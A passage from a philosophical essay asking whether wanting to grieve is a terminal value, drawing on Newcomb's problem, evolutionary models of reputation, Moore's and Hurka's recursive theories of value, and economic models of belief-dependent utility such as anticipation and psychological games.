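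Even if Yudkowsky had told Eby exactly how he learned that he should grieve, that would not have shown whether he wanted grief for its effects. Eby also claimed that Yudkowsky's brain was still expecting particular consequences when it produced the unhappiness. That would answer the question if it were true, but memories of formative experiences are mainly evidence about the past. If Yudkowsky had reinterpreted some memory and the wish to grieve had then disappeared, the wish might have depended on a mistaken expectation, or new experience might have undone a terminal value that earlier experience had created.

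### Dispositions that pay when the feeling does not

Eby asked what good unhappiness does once someone has died. Anyone defending grief by its effects might do better to look at what happens before the death.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people with commitment problems, in which they would gain by binding themselves to do something that will later be against their interest. Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing a man's briefcase, and going to court would cost the man more than the briefcase is worth. The thief will steal it if he thinks the man is purely calculating, but is less likely to if the man is known for his temper. If someone robs the man anyway, his anger will make him go to court at a loss, but his disposition to get angry has deterred other thieves. This works only if people can detect the disposition and can't easily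 fake it. Frank thought involuntary signs of emotion, such as blushing, make this possible to some extent.

Lloydian Aspects, a personal website, makes a similar suggestion about grief. If my best friend lost someone close to him and carried on as usual, I would suspect that he didn't care much about me either, and would look for a better friend. The site presents this as a conjecture and gives no evidence for it.

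In the comments on *Room for rent in North Berkeley house*, a later LessWrong post advertising a spare bedroom, one commenter described sending his unhappy girlfriend an essay about becoming happier. She had replied that sometimes she just wanted to be miserable. Another commenter sympathised, writing that she would prefer to be miserable if her entire family caught the plague and died. When someone asked how her misery would help anyone, she answered that she wanted to be someone who mourns her family. She compared this loosely to wanting to be someone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory.

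In Newcomb's problem, a player chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and $1,000. Before the choice, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the box if it predicted that the player would take only the box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Taking both adds $1,000 whatever the predictor has done, but if the predictor is reliable, players who take only the box ("one-boxers") usually end up far richer.

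The predictor needn't be very accurate. If it is right with probability p, one-boxers get 1,000,000p on average and two-boxers get 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, so one-boxers do better when p is above 0.5005. *Against Newcomb* (2025) quotes this figure from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Causal decision theorists still recommend taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. But Yudkowsky points out in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that even they agree anyone who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box.

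The predictor can be a person. *Newcomb's problem happened to me*, another LessWrong post, describes Joe, whose girlfriend will marry him if he proposes sincerely and leave him forever if he doesn't mean it. Joe thinks the marriage has a 10% chance of being unhappy. In that case, the option of leaving would be worth 125 units of utility to him, so it is worth 12.5 on average. This corresponds to the extra $1,000, and he can't keep that option and also propose sincerely. The post adds that the problem remains even if she is only 95% likely to react this way.

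By the same reasoning, a disposition to mourn can be worthwhile. On the scale of the four-outcome example, the pain of grieving is 5. Suppose that a close friendship is worth 20, and that a potential friend wants to be close only to people who would mourn them and judges this correctly with probability p. Suppose also that the friend has a 50% chance of dying first, and that someone with the disposition would grieve whether or not they had become close. If we leave out the badness of the death, which is the same either way, having the disposition is worth 20p − 2.5 and lacking it is worth 20(1 − p). Having it is therefore better if p is above 0.5625, which means the friend's judgement has to be only somewhat better than chance.

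Once the friend has died, though, grief lowers this agent's utility by 5 and brings nothing in return. An agent who cared only about friendship and pain would then take a drug to prevent the grief. A perceptive friend would have foreseen this and concluded that the agent was not really disposed to mourn. The disposition therefore has to last even after it stops benefiting the agent.

One way to have such a disposition is to want to grieve for its own sake. In that case, the commitment argument gives people an instrumental reason to have a terminal value, and someone who acquired the value this way would benefit from forgetting how they derived it, as Eby says people do. Eby could be right about where the value came from, and Yudkowsky could still be right that he wants nothing further from grief. Grief could also serve as a commitment because people can't help it, whether or not they want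 to feel it. That would explain why people grieve, but not why Yudkowsky chose not to train himself to feel less unhappy, which he believed he could do.

The commenter who compared mourning with one-boxing may not have had a reward in mind. She said only that she would mourn as part of being the kind of person who is disposed to mourn, and didn't say who would reward her for that disposition.

### Protecting people without grief

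In the same thread, a commenter replied that ideally he would do everything he could to prevent bad things and, if they happened anyway, not make matters worse by feeling miserable. He thought grief was bad in itself and tended to harm both the mourner and the survivors the mourner cared about. If he could not have protectiveness without grief, he would accept both. He suggested that evolution had made that trade-off, as if people would not reliably protect those they love unless harm to them also hurt the protector. But he thought the two were not logically inseparable, and that future minds might have protectiveness without grief. Another commenter mentioned cognitive behavioural therapy as an existing attempt at this.

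The reply is right that the case of grief differs from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the choice itself, so nobody can reliably take both boxes and also get the million. A friend presumably cares about loyalty and treats grief as evidence of it, so a mind that was loyal without grieving could have the friendship if it could prove its loyalty some other way.

Some people do want others to mourn them, and no other proof would satisfy them. But then the friend wants the grief for its own sake, so the terminal value is still there and just belongs to the friend instead of the mourner. Not everyone seems to have this wish, since the person in the thread who asked what good misery would do said they would not want their own loved ones to be miserable.

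In 2009, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that prevented deaths without feeling bad about them, so he had already accepted that protection doesn't require grief. Someone who wanted grief only because it makes people protect each other should be just as happy to build this AI as one that grieved, and should prefer it if grieving would be painful. That person shouldn't care whether the AI was sentient, although Yudkowsky did.

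A defender of the effects view can answer that the example removes only one of grief's effects. Perhaps Yudkowsky sensed that a sentient being who felt nothing about deaths would be dangerous to live alongside, just as a friend who shrugs off a death seems unreliable. He gave no such reason, and he specified that the AI would act to prevent deaths. But this explanation is hard to rule out, because people may react to the imagined AI as they would to a human who felt nothing.

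### An evolutionary explanation of valuing virtue

Eby looked for the source of the value in one person's past, while Wiegman and Dale (2024), in *The co-evolution of virtue and desert*, look for the source of a closely related value in natural selection. They criticise the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that loving good things and hating bad ones are themselves good. Being pained by an evil is one way of hating it, so on his view grief at a death would be good in itself.

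Their explanation starts from cooperation between unrelated animals that may never meet again. Cleaner wrasse eat the parasites on larger reef fish, but sometimes bite healthy flesh instead. A reef fish that sees a wrasse do this to another fish becomes less likely to let that wrasse clean it. Biologists call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity, because individuals gain or lose through their reputation with third parties.

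Theorists study reputation with the donation game, in which a donor can give up some of their own payoff to provide a larger benefit to a recipient. In the 1990s Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated players whose reputations rose whenever they gave. They found that a strategy of giving only to players with good reputations could spread but didn't last, because players who refused to help a known cheat damaged their own reputations. This gave an advantage to players who helped everyone. Players who helped nobody could then exploit them, and the cycle began again.

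In Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa's model, the judgement of a donor depends on the donor's action and both players' reputations. Each player is either good or bad, and the donor either gives or refuses, which makes eight situations to judge and 2⁸ = 256 possible systems of judgement. They tested each system with 16 rules for deciding when to give. Only eight systems, known as the "leading eight", could maintain a high level of cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies when paired with a suitable rule. All eight judge five of the situations the same way and differ only in the other three.

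| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Donor gives | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Judged good | Judged bad |
| Bad | Good | Judged good | Judged bad |
| Good | Bad | Systems differ | Judged good |
| Bad | Bad | Systems differ | Systems differ |

Later simulations supported only some of the eight systems. When players kept private reputation scores on a finer scale, the four most stable systems all gave a bad donor no credit for refusing to help a bad recipient. In another model, where players judged privately and sometimes made mistakes, only one of the eight could evolve and keep cooperation high.

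Players who follow these systems approve of those who treat good players well, whatever they themselves stand to gain. Wiegman and Dale conclude that humans evolved to treat virtue as good in itself, and that this tendency spread because of its effects. As evidence that the tendency develops early, they cite an experiment in which ten-month-old infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when a person who had divided strawberries unfairly was rewarded. They concede that the models describe behaviour rather than intuitions, but think that any brain able to follow such rules would need something like intuition to do so.

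They then argue that these intuitions are not good evidence that virtue is good in itself. Suppose you feel sure that your friend Monica is a robot, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Monica might still be a robot, but your feeling no longer gives you any reason to think so. Similarly, if selection gave people their intuitions about virtue because of the effects, it would be a coincidence if those intuitions were true.

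The models contain neither deaths nor feelings, and a player can refuse to help a cheat without feeling pain. Extending the explanation to grief would therefore require a further conjecture, such as that mourners seem more reliable as allies.

Wiegman and Dale also hesitate to call the value of virtue instrumental, and prefer to call it "derived". A population in which nobody ever helps is stable too, but they would not say that refusing to help evolved in order to keep cooperation low. In their view, a stable strategy functions to stop rival strategies from spreading, and this may benefit the population of players who follow it rather than any individual. So even if selection did produce the wish to grieve, grieving might not do the mourner any good.

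### Where a value came from and what it is now

Suppose selection did favour people who wanted to grieve, because others found them better allies. A person could want to grieve without any belief about allies, and would then have no reason to stop wanting it on learning that grief no longer attracts allies. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, and adoptive parents who know this don't stop loving their children.

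Wiegman and Dale accept that, on a subjectivist view, something has intrinsic value for a person because they desire it for its own sake, and that explaining how the desire arose doesn't change the fact that they have it. They argue against objective intrinsic value, the claim that virtue is good whether or not anyone wants it, and doubt that their argument extends to subjectivist views.

Even against objective value, the argument may prove too much. Some philosophers worry that if evolutionary explanations discredited any moral beliefs, they would discredit all of them. Wiegman and Dale answer that they have specific evidence about virtue and desert and make no claim about other moral beliefs. But there is good reason to think that animals evolved to dislike pain because disliking it helps them, and few people conclude that pain isn't bad in itself. A defender could reply that people know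 pain is bad from feeling it and don't have to rely on an intuition. The argument could then still cast doubt on the claim that it is good to be pained by someone else's death, without casting doubt on the claims that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

This argument therefore does not affect Yudkowsky's statement that he wants to be unhappy about deaths, since that concerns only what he wants. It could undermine his remark about the AI, that a sentient citizen should feel bad about deaths, because he meant this to apply to a mind that might not want to feel that way. If his only reason is the intuition that a mind without grief would be a worse one, and selection produced that intuition for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, he needs another argument.

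## The view that a feeling takes its value from its object by rule

Anyone who gives grief its own term in a utility function has to choose the term's size and sign. In the example function −100D − 5G + 8DG, any number larger than 5 would have worked as well as 8. Some philosophers think the choice is more limited, because the value of an attitude follows by a rule from the value of its object. On their view, if a death is bad, it follows that grief at it is good. Such a theory is recursive if the rule also applies to attitudes toward other attitudes. These philosophers are writing about what is good, while a utility function represents what someone prefers, but a person could accept their rule as a description of their own preferences.

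### Wholes and parts

The starting point is G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore argued that we shouldn't assume a whole is worth the sum of its parts. He thought being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. The object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and consciousness alone can't account for the rest, since people are also conscious of dull things. Most of the value must therefore belong to the combination, which philosophers call an organic unity.

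Yudkowsky's remark that music has no value without a listener describes an organic unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) also uses music to explain Moore's view, and adds that the listener has to enjoy or admire the beauty they hear. Moore was at first more willing than Yudkowsky to value things that nobody perceives. In 1903 he argued that a beautiful world without minds would be better than an ugly one, but by 1912 he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness.

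Moore distinguished a part from a means. If the laws of nature were different, we might get the same good without the means that now produces it, but no change in those laws could give us a whole without its parts. So a listener is not a means to the value of music. Grief could likewise be a necessary part of something valuable without causing anything valuable, and a person who wanted it for that reason would not want it for its effects.

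In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore distinguished two kinds of value. A thing's value "as a whole" comes only from the combination of its parts, while its value "on the whole" also includes the values of the parts themselves. In the four-outcome example, a mourned death has parts worth −100 and −5 and a value of 8 as a whole, so its value on the whole is −97.

Moore insisted that a part keeps the same value wherever it occurs, so for him the grief is always worth −5. Jonathan Dancy, a more recent philosopher, holds that the value of the part itself can change. On his view, grief could be worth −5 when nobody has died and 3 when somebody has. *Two kinds of holism about values* compares the two positions in a formal model and prefers Moore's, partly because Dancy's multiplies values needlessly. A utility function cannot settle the matter, because one can write the same function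 in several ways:

−100D − 5G + 8DG = −100D + (8D − 5)G = (8G − 100)D − 5G

The first version has a separate term for the combination, as Moore would want. In the second, the death changes the value of the grief. In the third, the grief makes the death less bad, at −92 instead of −100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* raises a similar question about people who enjoy someone else's pain: why think the pleasure is bad because of the pain, rather than the pain worse because someone enjoyed it? Yudkowsky said he would be less valuable if he didn't grieve, which is closer to the second version than to the third. But all three lead to the same choices, so nobody could tell from his behaviour which he had in mind.

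### Four rules for attitudes

Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, found four rules about attitudes scattered through Moore's book. Franz Brentano and Hastings Rashdall had stated similar rules before Moore, and W. D. Ross did so after him. Hurka has developed them into a theory of virtue and vice, which Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka’s Recursive Account*, simplifies to six clauses. Two base clauses provide the first values:

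- Pleasure is good.
- Pain is evil.

Four recursive clauses then assign values to attitudes:

- Loving good: pleasure about something good is good.
- Loving evil: pleasure about something evil is evil.
- Hating good: pain about something good is evil.
- Hating evil: pain about something evil is good.

The rule works like multiplying positive and negative numbers. A positive attitude to a good and a negative attitude to an evil are both good, while a positive attitude to an evil and a negative attitude to a good are both evil. Pleasure at a friend's success and compassion are therefore good, and gloating and envy are evil.

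Hurka's own version, in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010), covers more than pleasure and pain. Loving something includes wanting it and working for it as well as enjoying it, and knowledge is a basic good alongside pleasure. A person can also love a good thing without thinking of it as good, as when they want to know something out of curiosity. A grieving person therefore doesn't need a theory about why death is bad.

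The base clauses don't mention death. To apply the rules to grief, a defender could add death to the list of basic evils, or treat grief as a way of loving the life that has ended. Either way, grief at a death is good. By the same rules, being glad that one can grieve is also good, and so is someone else's pleasure at that gladness. Yudkowsky's wish to be a person who feels bad about deaths is an attitude toward another attitude, so these rules may capture some of the structural complication he had in mind.

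In the older versions of the theory, indifference to an evil is neither good nor bad, but Hurka thought it was bad. The notes to *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue* (1997) mention further principles that make indifference to goods and evils an evil in itself, and *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001) classes callousness as a vice of indifference.

Hurka adds that attitudes should be in proportion to their objects. If one person's pain is five times as intense as another's, we should ideally be five times as pained by it, though falling slightly short is not a vice. This seems to require as much grief for a stranger as for a friend. In *Value Theory*, Hurka suggests that a child's pain may be a greater evil from the parent's point of view than from anyone else's. Moore could not easily accept this, because he thought goodness was a simple property that a thing either has or lacks. A utility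 function belongs to one agent, so it can assign −100 to a friend's death and −1 to a stranger's.

The rules make direct encoding somewhat less arbitrary, because a defender no longer has to decide separately whether each attitude has positive or negative value. They also give no support to someone who values grief only on Tuesdays, since the day makes no difference to how bad the death is. Hurka also holds that attitudes to neutral things are neutral. But he describes such principles as structural, meaning that they show what our judgements about compassion, envy and malice have in common without deriving those judgements from anything more basic. A person who doubts that compassion is good in itself will therefore doubt the rule for the same reason.

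### A pleasant world and a kind one

Hurka therefore relies on cases. One, from *Virtue as Loving the Good* (Hurka 1992), compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, natural conditions are good and people live very pleasantly, but they care only about themselves. In the second, resources are scarcer and there is some disease, but people care about each other's happiness and take pleasure in it. Their altruism makes them happier, but not enough to offset the harsher conditions, so the second world contains less pleasure overall. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, has to prefer the first. Wiegman and Dale, who quote the passage, accept that many reasonable people would rather create the second.

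The comparison usefully makes the altruists less happy, so nobody can explain the preference by saying that altruism makes people happier. But readers may still imagine that altruists would cope better with the next disaster, and the evolutionary explanation of valuing virtue would also account for the preference.

The altruists in the passage also share each other's pleasures, but sharing pain is a harder case. Suppose they suffer whenever a neighbour falls ill, which lowers total pleasure further. Someone might still choose the second world while wishing that its people could enjoy each other's happiness without this suffering. That choice would support the rule about loving good but not the rule about hating evil, on which the value of grief depends.

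### Compassion as both good and evil

When a woman feels pain at her friend's pain, her state is evil by the base clause for pain and good by the rule about hating evil. Hurka accepts that it is both. He points out that people sometimes keep bad news from their friends to spare them the pain of sympathising. This would make little sense if compassionate pain were simply good, since we would then have a reason to tell our friends about every misfortune.

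In the same way, Hurka thinks that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure and evil as malicious. He thinks the evil is usually greater, but that intense pleasure at someone's mild distress, as when people laugh at a slightly cruel joke, can be good on balance. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, extends the point to people's attitudes to themselves. Shame at one's own malicious desire is unpleasant but fits its object.

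These two judgments match the two grief terms in the function, −5 for the pain and 8 for the fitting response. They also explain how a man could want to grieve for his brother and still hope that his frail mother never hears the news.

### Hiller's objection

Some philosophers think Hurka assigns too much value to malicious pleasure. On what he calls the conditionality view, pleasure in something evil is not good at all. Hurka argues that a recursive theory of this kind cannot include this view without being circular.

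To include it, the base clause for pleasure needs an exception for pleasures about evil things. But some things, such as malicious pleasure, are evil only because of the recursive clause about loving evil. We therefore have to apply that clause before the base clause, to know which pleasures to exclude. Yet we can't apply the recursive clauses until we know from the base clause which pleasures are good.

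Hiller works through a chain of three people in which A enjoys something, B feels envious pain at A's pleasure, and C enjoys B's pain. If A's pleasure is the taste of chocolate, the clauses imply the following values for the chain.

| | Hurka's clauses | Hiller's revised clauses |
|---|---|---|
| A's pleasure in the taste | Good as pleasure | Good as pleasure |
| B's pain at A's pleasure | Evil as pain, and evil as hating a good | Evil as hating a good |
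| C's pleasure at B's pain | Good as pleasure, but evil as loving an evil | Evil as loving an evil |

A supporter of the conditionality view wants to deny that C's pleasure is good. To do so, they must first show that B's envy is evil, which depends on A's pleasure being good. But they can show that A's pleasure is good only by using the base clause, which was supposed to come last.

In this simplified version, the chain doesn't quite produce the circle, because the base clause for pain makes B's pain evil whatever the pain is about. The difficulty is clearer if B feels no pain and only wants to spoil A's pleasure. Hurka's full account also covers desires, and under it B's desire is evil only because A's pleasure is good.

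Hiller replies that the circle comes from an unusual feature of Hurka's clauses. Recursive definitions normally separate the base cases from the rest. For example, the natural numbers can be defined with two clauses: 1 is a natural number, and if n is a natural number, so is n + 1. The first clause applies only to 1, whereas Hurka's first clause applies to every pleasure, including pleasures about other pleasures, which the recursive clauses evaluate again.

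So Hiller narrows the base clauses. A pleasure is a basic good only if it is about nothing, like the taste of chocolate, or about something neutral. Pains are basic evils on the same terms. Any basic goods and evils other than pleasures and pains go on a separate list, and Hurka's four rules cover all other pleasures and pains. We can then start with A and work up the chain, and C's pleasure turns out to be evil and in no way good. Hurka had thought supporters of the conditionality view could escape the circle only by removing pleasure from the basic goods, so that pleasure in neutral things would not be good. Hiller's clauses escape the circle while still counting such pleasure as good.

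Hurka's argument therefore shows only that we can't make an exception to a base clause that covers all pleasures and then apply the clauses to everything in a fixed order. It does not show that the conditionality view is false or that a recursive theory must exclude it.

Hiller admits that a circle would remain if A's pleasure were itself about B's pain or C's pleasure, but calls this a practical impossibility. That seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because two friends can each enjoy the other's enjoyment. We can usually break the circle by assigning the feelings to different times, since one friend's smile pleases the other a moment later. If the feelings are simultaneous and about nothing but each other, Hiller's clauses can't assign a value to either, because each value depends on the other.

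The revision also changes the value of grief. If painful attitudes to evils are good rather than evil, the −5 no longer applies when the friend has really died, and a mourned death is worth −100 + 8 = −92. Hiller sees that this makes it hard to explain why we spare our friends bad news, and offers a second version in which all pain is evil and there are no rules about hating. Compassion then merely seems good, because it tends to accompany good things, such as wishing someone well or helping them. Without the 8, a mourned death is worth −105, and the agent would rather feel nothing.

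Someone who wants to grieve for its own sake but admits that grief hurts needs both terms, so Hurka's clauses suit them better than either of Hiller's versions. One state can be both good and evil, just as a job can be both well paid and dull, and we have no trouble weighing one aspect against the other. Hiller finds the combination odd because we usually think of good and evil as opposite ends of a scale.

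### How much an attitude can be worth

The four rules determine whether an attitude is good but not how good, and the philosophers who accepted them disagreed widely about the degree. Ross held that virtue is infinitely more valuable than any other good. Hurka objects that a virtuous person in constant agony would then have an overwhelmingly good life, better than that of someone slightly less virtuous who lived in ecstasy. Rashdall made the weaker claim that an attitude is always worth more than its object.

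Moore took the opposite view of compassion. He thought that real suffering together with compassion for it is always bad on the whole, so the compassion can't justify the existence of the suffering. But where suffering already exists, he thought compassion for it was worth having for its own sake. The four-outcome function likewise ranks a mourned death above an unmourned one and below no death at all.

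Hurka generalises Moore's claim and holds that every attitude is worth less than its object. He argues that having a vicious impulse and feeling ashamed of it can't be better than having neither the impulse nor the shame. The limit applies only between an attitude and its own object. If attitudes can be worth up to half as much as their objects, then pursuing ten units of pleasure for someone else can be worth five units, which is more than a single unit of one's own pleasure.

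*Virtue is a Great Moral Good* disputes that virtue is such a modest good, and defends an Aristotelian view against Hurka's criticisms. Aristotelians hold that the value of virtue is different from the goodness consequentialists find in states of affairs, and in some sense greater. If they are right, it may be a mistake to add a number for virtuous grief to a number for the death.

If we do add them, we can work out how much Hurka's limit allows. The calculations from here on use the invented numbers of the four-outcome example. If we replace the 8 with c, the value of grief as a fitting response, a mourned death is worth −105 + c, so the agent prefers it to no death only if c is more than 105. Hurka's limit keeps c below 100, which rules this out.

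But the limit still permits some alarming preferences. If c is 99, a mourned death is worth −6. The agent would be indifferent between a certain, mourned death and a lottery with a 94% chance that the friend lives and nobody grieves, and a 6% chance that the friend dies unmourned. It would therefore turn down a 90% chance of saving the friend, with no grief if the attempt failed, and choose the mourned death instead. With c at 8, the agent was indifferent when the chance of saving the friend was 3%. Anyone who thought even 3% was too high needs a rule that makes an attitude worth only a small fraction of its object, not just less than it.

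### Many mourners

The limit also compares one attitude with one object, while many people may mourn the same death. Suppose that each mourner contributes 8 for a fitting response and −5 for the pain, a net gain of 3. With n mourners, the total is

−100 + 3n

With 33 mourners, this is −1. With 34 it is 2, so a death with 34 mourners is better than no death at all, even though each mourner's grief is worth far less than 100, as Hurka requires. Moore and Hurka wanted to avoid this sort of conclusion.

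In the original function, G represents only the agent's own grief, so an agent who cares about nobody else's would not face this problem at a single funeral. But someone who accepts the rule thinks grief is good whoever feels it, and Yudkowsky thought any sentient citizen should feel bad about deaths. The problem can also arise for one person over time. If a widow's mourning adds a net 3 every year, after 34 years her husband's death counts as good overall. This makes Eby's question about how long the unhappiness should last harder to dismiss than it seemed.

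The obvious remedy is to cap the value of all the fitting grief at a death, so that it can't outweigh the badness of the death. Suppose the 8s for each mourner's fitting grief add up to at most 100, while every mourner's pain still counts in full. The overall total is then always negative, but it rises to −64 with twelve mourners and falls to −65 with thirteen. Each further mourner lowers it by 5. On this view, the thirteenth person who loved the dead man should prefer to feel nothing, although their grief is just like everyone else's. Letting each successive mourner count for a little less has a similar result, and it also requires us to decide who comes first.

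Another possibility is to average the mourners' contributions, which gives −97 however many there are. Hurka points out a serious drawback of averaging when he discusses how to combine value across lives and populations. Applied to pain, it implies that adding a pain milder than the average improves things.

A third remedy drops the claim that grief at a death is good and keeps only the claim that indifference to it is evil. Suppose that everyone close to the friend counts for −8 if they feel nothing and −5 if they grieve. For one such person, the function becomes

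−108D − 5G + 8DG

The interaction term is the same as before, so the agent still prefers grieving at a death by a margin of 3. No number of mourners can now make a death good, because each one makes the total worse, though by less than if they felt nothing. It also follows that a man with no friends or family dies a better death (−100) than a man whose wife mourns him (−105). Some people will accept this because they think a death is worse when it hurts more people. Others think it is good for someone to be mourned, and they will have to look for a cap.

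Yudkowsky's statement that he would be less valuable without the feeling fits either version of the utility function. With only one potential mourner, both versions lead to the same choice between grieving and feeling nothing, but they differ on whether it is better to have mourners at all.

### Attitudes to attitudes

Because the rules apply again and again, one death can also give rise to an endless series of goods: grief at it, gladness that one can grieve, someone else's approval of that gladness, and so on. Suppose that the attitude at each level is worth a fixed fraction r of the one beneath it, and leave aside how pleasant or painful the attitudes are. If the death is worth −100, the attitudes are together worth

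100r + 100r² + 100r³ + … = 100r / (1 − r)

This sum is finite whenever r is less than 1. In the four-outcome example, r is 0.08 because the grief is worth 8. The sum is about 8.7, so all the levels above grief add only about 0.7. On this account, wanting to be a person who grieves would have real but very small value.

Even a finite sum can be too large. If r is 0.5, the attitudes are together worth as much as the death is bad, and if r is 0.6 they are worth 150. Hurka requires each attitude to be worth less than its object, but that doesn't guarantee a finite sum. The levels could be worth 51, 50.5, 50.25 and so on, always falling but never below 50, and their sum would have no limit. On Rashdall's view, where an attitude is always worth more than its object, every level would add more than the one before. Even Moore did not have the values fall at every level. Hurka notes with surprise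 that Moore thought it better to love someone's love of the love of beauty than to love their love of beauty.

The sum also assumes one attitude at each level. If thirteen people have a fitting attitude to the death, thirteen have one to each of those attitudes, and so on, each level is worth 13 × 0.08 = 1.04 times the level beneath, and the total again has no limit. No real series goes on for long, because people soon lose track of attitudes to attitudes, but a theory of value shouldn't have to rely on that fact to avoid the conclusion that a death is a good thing.

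### Grief at what someone believes

The rules leave open whether the object of an attitude has to be real. Moore thought that compassion for real suffering is better, as a whole, than compassion for King Lear, because it includes a true belief that the suffering exists. He also thought that compassion resting on a false belief is worse than the ordinary response to fiction.

Hurka doubts that the truth of the belief always matters. A man who enjoys what he believes is a victim's real pain seems no less vicious if, unknown to him, the victim is acting. By the same reasoning, a woman who mourns because of a mistaken report responds to the news as she should. If the value of her grief depends on its object as she understands it, the 8 counts as well as the −5, and her mistaken grief is worth 3 instead of the −5 it was worth in the four-outcome function.

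Hurka does think that success in the world can add value. If a person devotes his life to preserving Venice, many people think it better if his work helps save the city than if the city survives for some unrelated reason. So one could split the 8, giving 5 for grief at a death the agent believes has happened and 3 more if the death is real. On balance, grief at a real death would still be worth 3 and grief at a false report would be worth 0. The utility function would then need one variable for what the agent believes and another for whether the friend has died.

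## The view that utility must depend on beliefs

Economists who model emotions routinely include a variable for what the agent believes or expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, explain why with an example from Dufwenberg's earlier work. Dufwenberg had just failed to win a million dollars and was not at all disappointed. He would have been disappointed if he had been nearly certain of winning a million at poker and then lost to a lucky card. He has the same amount of money in both cases, so a utility function over money alone can't distinguish them.

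A defender of direct encoding might treat the expectation as one more feature of the outcome, as with grief. That works for some feelings, but for others the agent's expectations depend on what it plans to do, and then the usual method of picking the best option can fail.

### Anxiety before the event

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, keep expected utility theory but change the prizes. The prizes in a lottery are usually things like money or health. In their theory the prizes are psychological states, and a function φ turns the agent's physical situation and the uncertainty still ahead into a state of mind. With two periods, total utility is

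V = u₁(φ(z₁, l₂)) + E[u₂(z₂)]

Here z₁ is what happens in the first period, l₂ is the lottery the agent still faces, and z₂ is its result. The first term is the value of the agent's state of mind, such as hope or anxiety, while waiting. The second is the ordinary expected utility of the result. The agent can also care about things other than states of mind, since u₂ can depend on whether a friend is really alive.

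Letting utility depend on beliefs can explain why some people decline to learn the result of a genetic test. An agent who cares only about future health has no reason to refuse free information, because they can ignore it if it is useless. But people may find some uncertainty easier to live with than bad news. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of carrying a harmful gene, and the waiting period is worth 0 if they know they don't carry it, −10 if they know they do, and −2 if they are unsure. Hearing the result lowers the average value of the waiting period from −2 to −5, so they will decline unless knowing would lead to better treatment worth more than 3.

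No utility function over carrying or not carrying the gene could produce these numbers. Expected utility is an average, so if the two certainties are worth 0 and −10, an even chance between them has to be worth −5. One could split the outcomes into "carries the gene after living with a 50% risk" and so on, but then every change in the probability would create new outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin's objection to including regret in the outcomes would apply here too, because lotteries with different probabilities would no longer share the outcomes that the Independence axiom compares.

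Refusals like this are only suggestive evidence that utility depends on beliefs, since some people may refuse because they worry about who else would see the result. Anxiety can also make people want information. When Caplin and Leahy apply their theory to investment, they assume that anxiety grows with the variance of the outcome. This helps explain why investors accept low returns on safe assets in exchange for peace of mind. Someone with this kind of anxiety would want the genetic test, because either result would end the uncertainty.

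Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, gives another reason to want news early. An employee hears that she will get a bonus, equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000. If she waits to find out which, she will be either disappointed or pleasantly surprised. If she minds disappointment more than she enjoys pleasant surprises, she will ask for the amount now, before she gets used to expecting something in between.

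### Why preferences change when the waiting is over

In the four-outcome example, a friend's death is worth −97 if the agent grieves and −100 if not. Suppose the friend is certain to die soon, and expecting to grieve fills the agent with a dread worth −4. Before the death, the total is −101 with grief and −100 without, so the agent would like to be someone who won't grieve. After the death, the agent can't undo the dread, so the comparison is again between −97 and −100, and the agent wants to grieve.

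If a drug taken beforehand would permanently prevent grief, the agent will take it. If the only drug works after the death, the agent can foresee that they will refuse it. They will therefore dread the grief, go through it, and end up with −101, even though they would have preferred −100 at the start.

The agent's values haven't changed, since the same sum applies at both times. Kőszegi shows that people can be inconsistent in this way even if their preferences are identical in every period. If someone correctly predicts a later choice, that choice affects their earlier expectations and the feelings that come with them. But by the time they make the choice, those feelings are fixed. Kőszegi gives the example of a dieter who wishes she would have perfect self-control, but would splurge a little if she expected to have it.

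Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. A person who is pessimistic about her life may become too listless to exercise or study, and her life then goes as badly as she expected. If she had been more hopeful, she would have had the energy to do both, and her hope would have proved correct. Kőszegi calls each of these outcomes a personal equilibrium, meaning that the person's choices are optimal given her expectations and her expectations correctly predict her choices. One equilibrium may be much better for her than the other, yet she may be unable to move to it by choosing differently.

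Kőszegi also proves that caring about anticipation changes behaviour only if it produces self-fulfilling expectations of this kind, inconsistency over time, or a preference about when to receive information. Otherwise, the person chooses exactly like someone who cares only about physical outcomes, which limits what we can learn about feelings from choices.

### When someone else's expectations matter

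Some feelings depend on what other people expect. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989 to model such feelings. As in an ordinary game, the rules determine what each player can do and what each receives, but the players' utilities depend on beliefs as well as on the outcome. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory to beliefs that players revise during play.

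The 1989 paper opens with a woman who can send a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. If she thinks he expects flowers, she sends chocolates, and vice versa. His expectations must be correct in equilibrium, so she can't be sure to send either gift, and in the only equilibrium she chooses each with equal probability. But an ordinary finite game where only one player moves always has an equilibrium in which that player doesn't randomise. The three economists concluded that her preferences couldn't be represented just by changing the payoffs of "flowers" and "chocolates".

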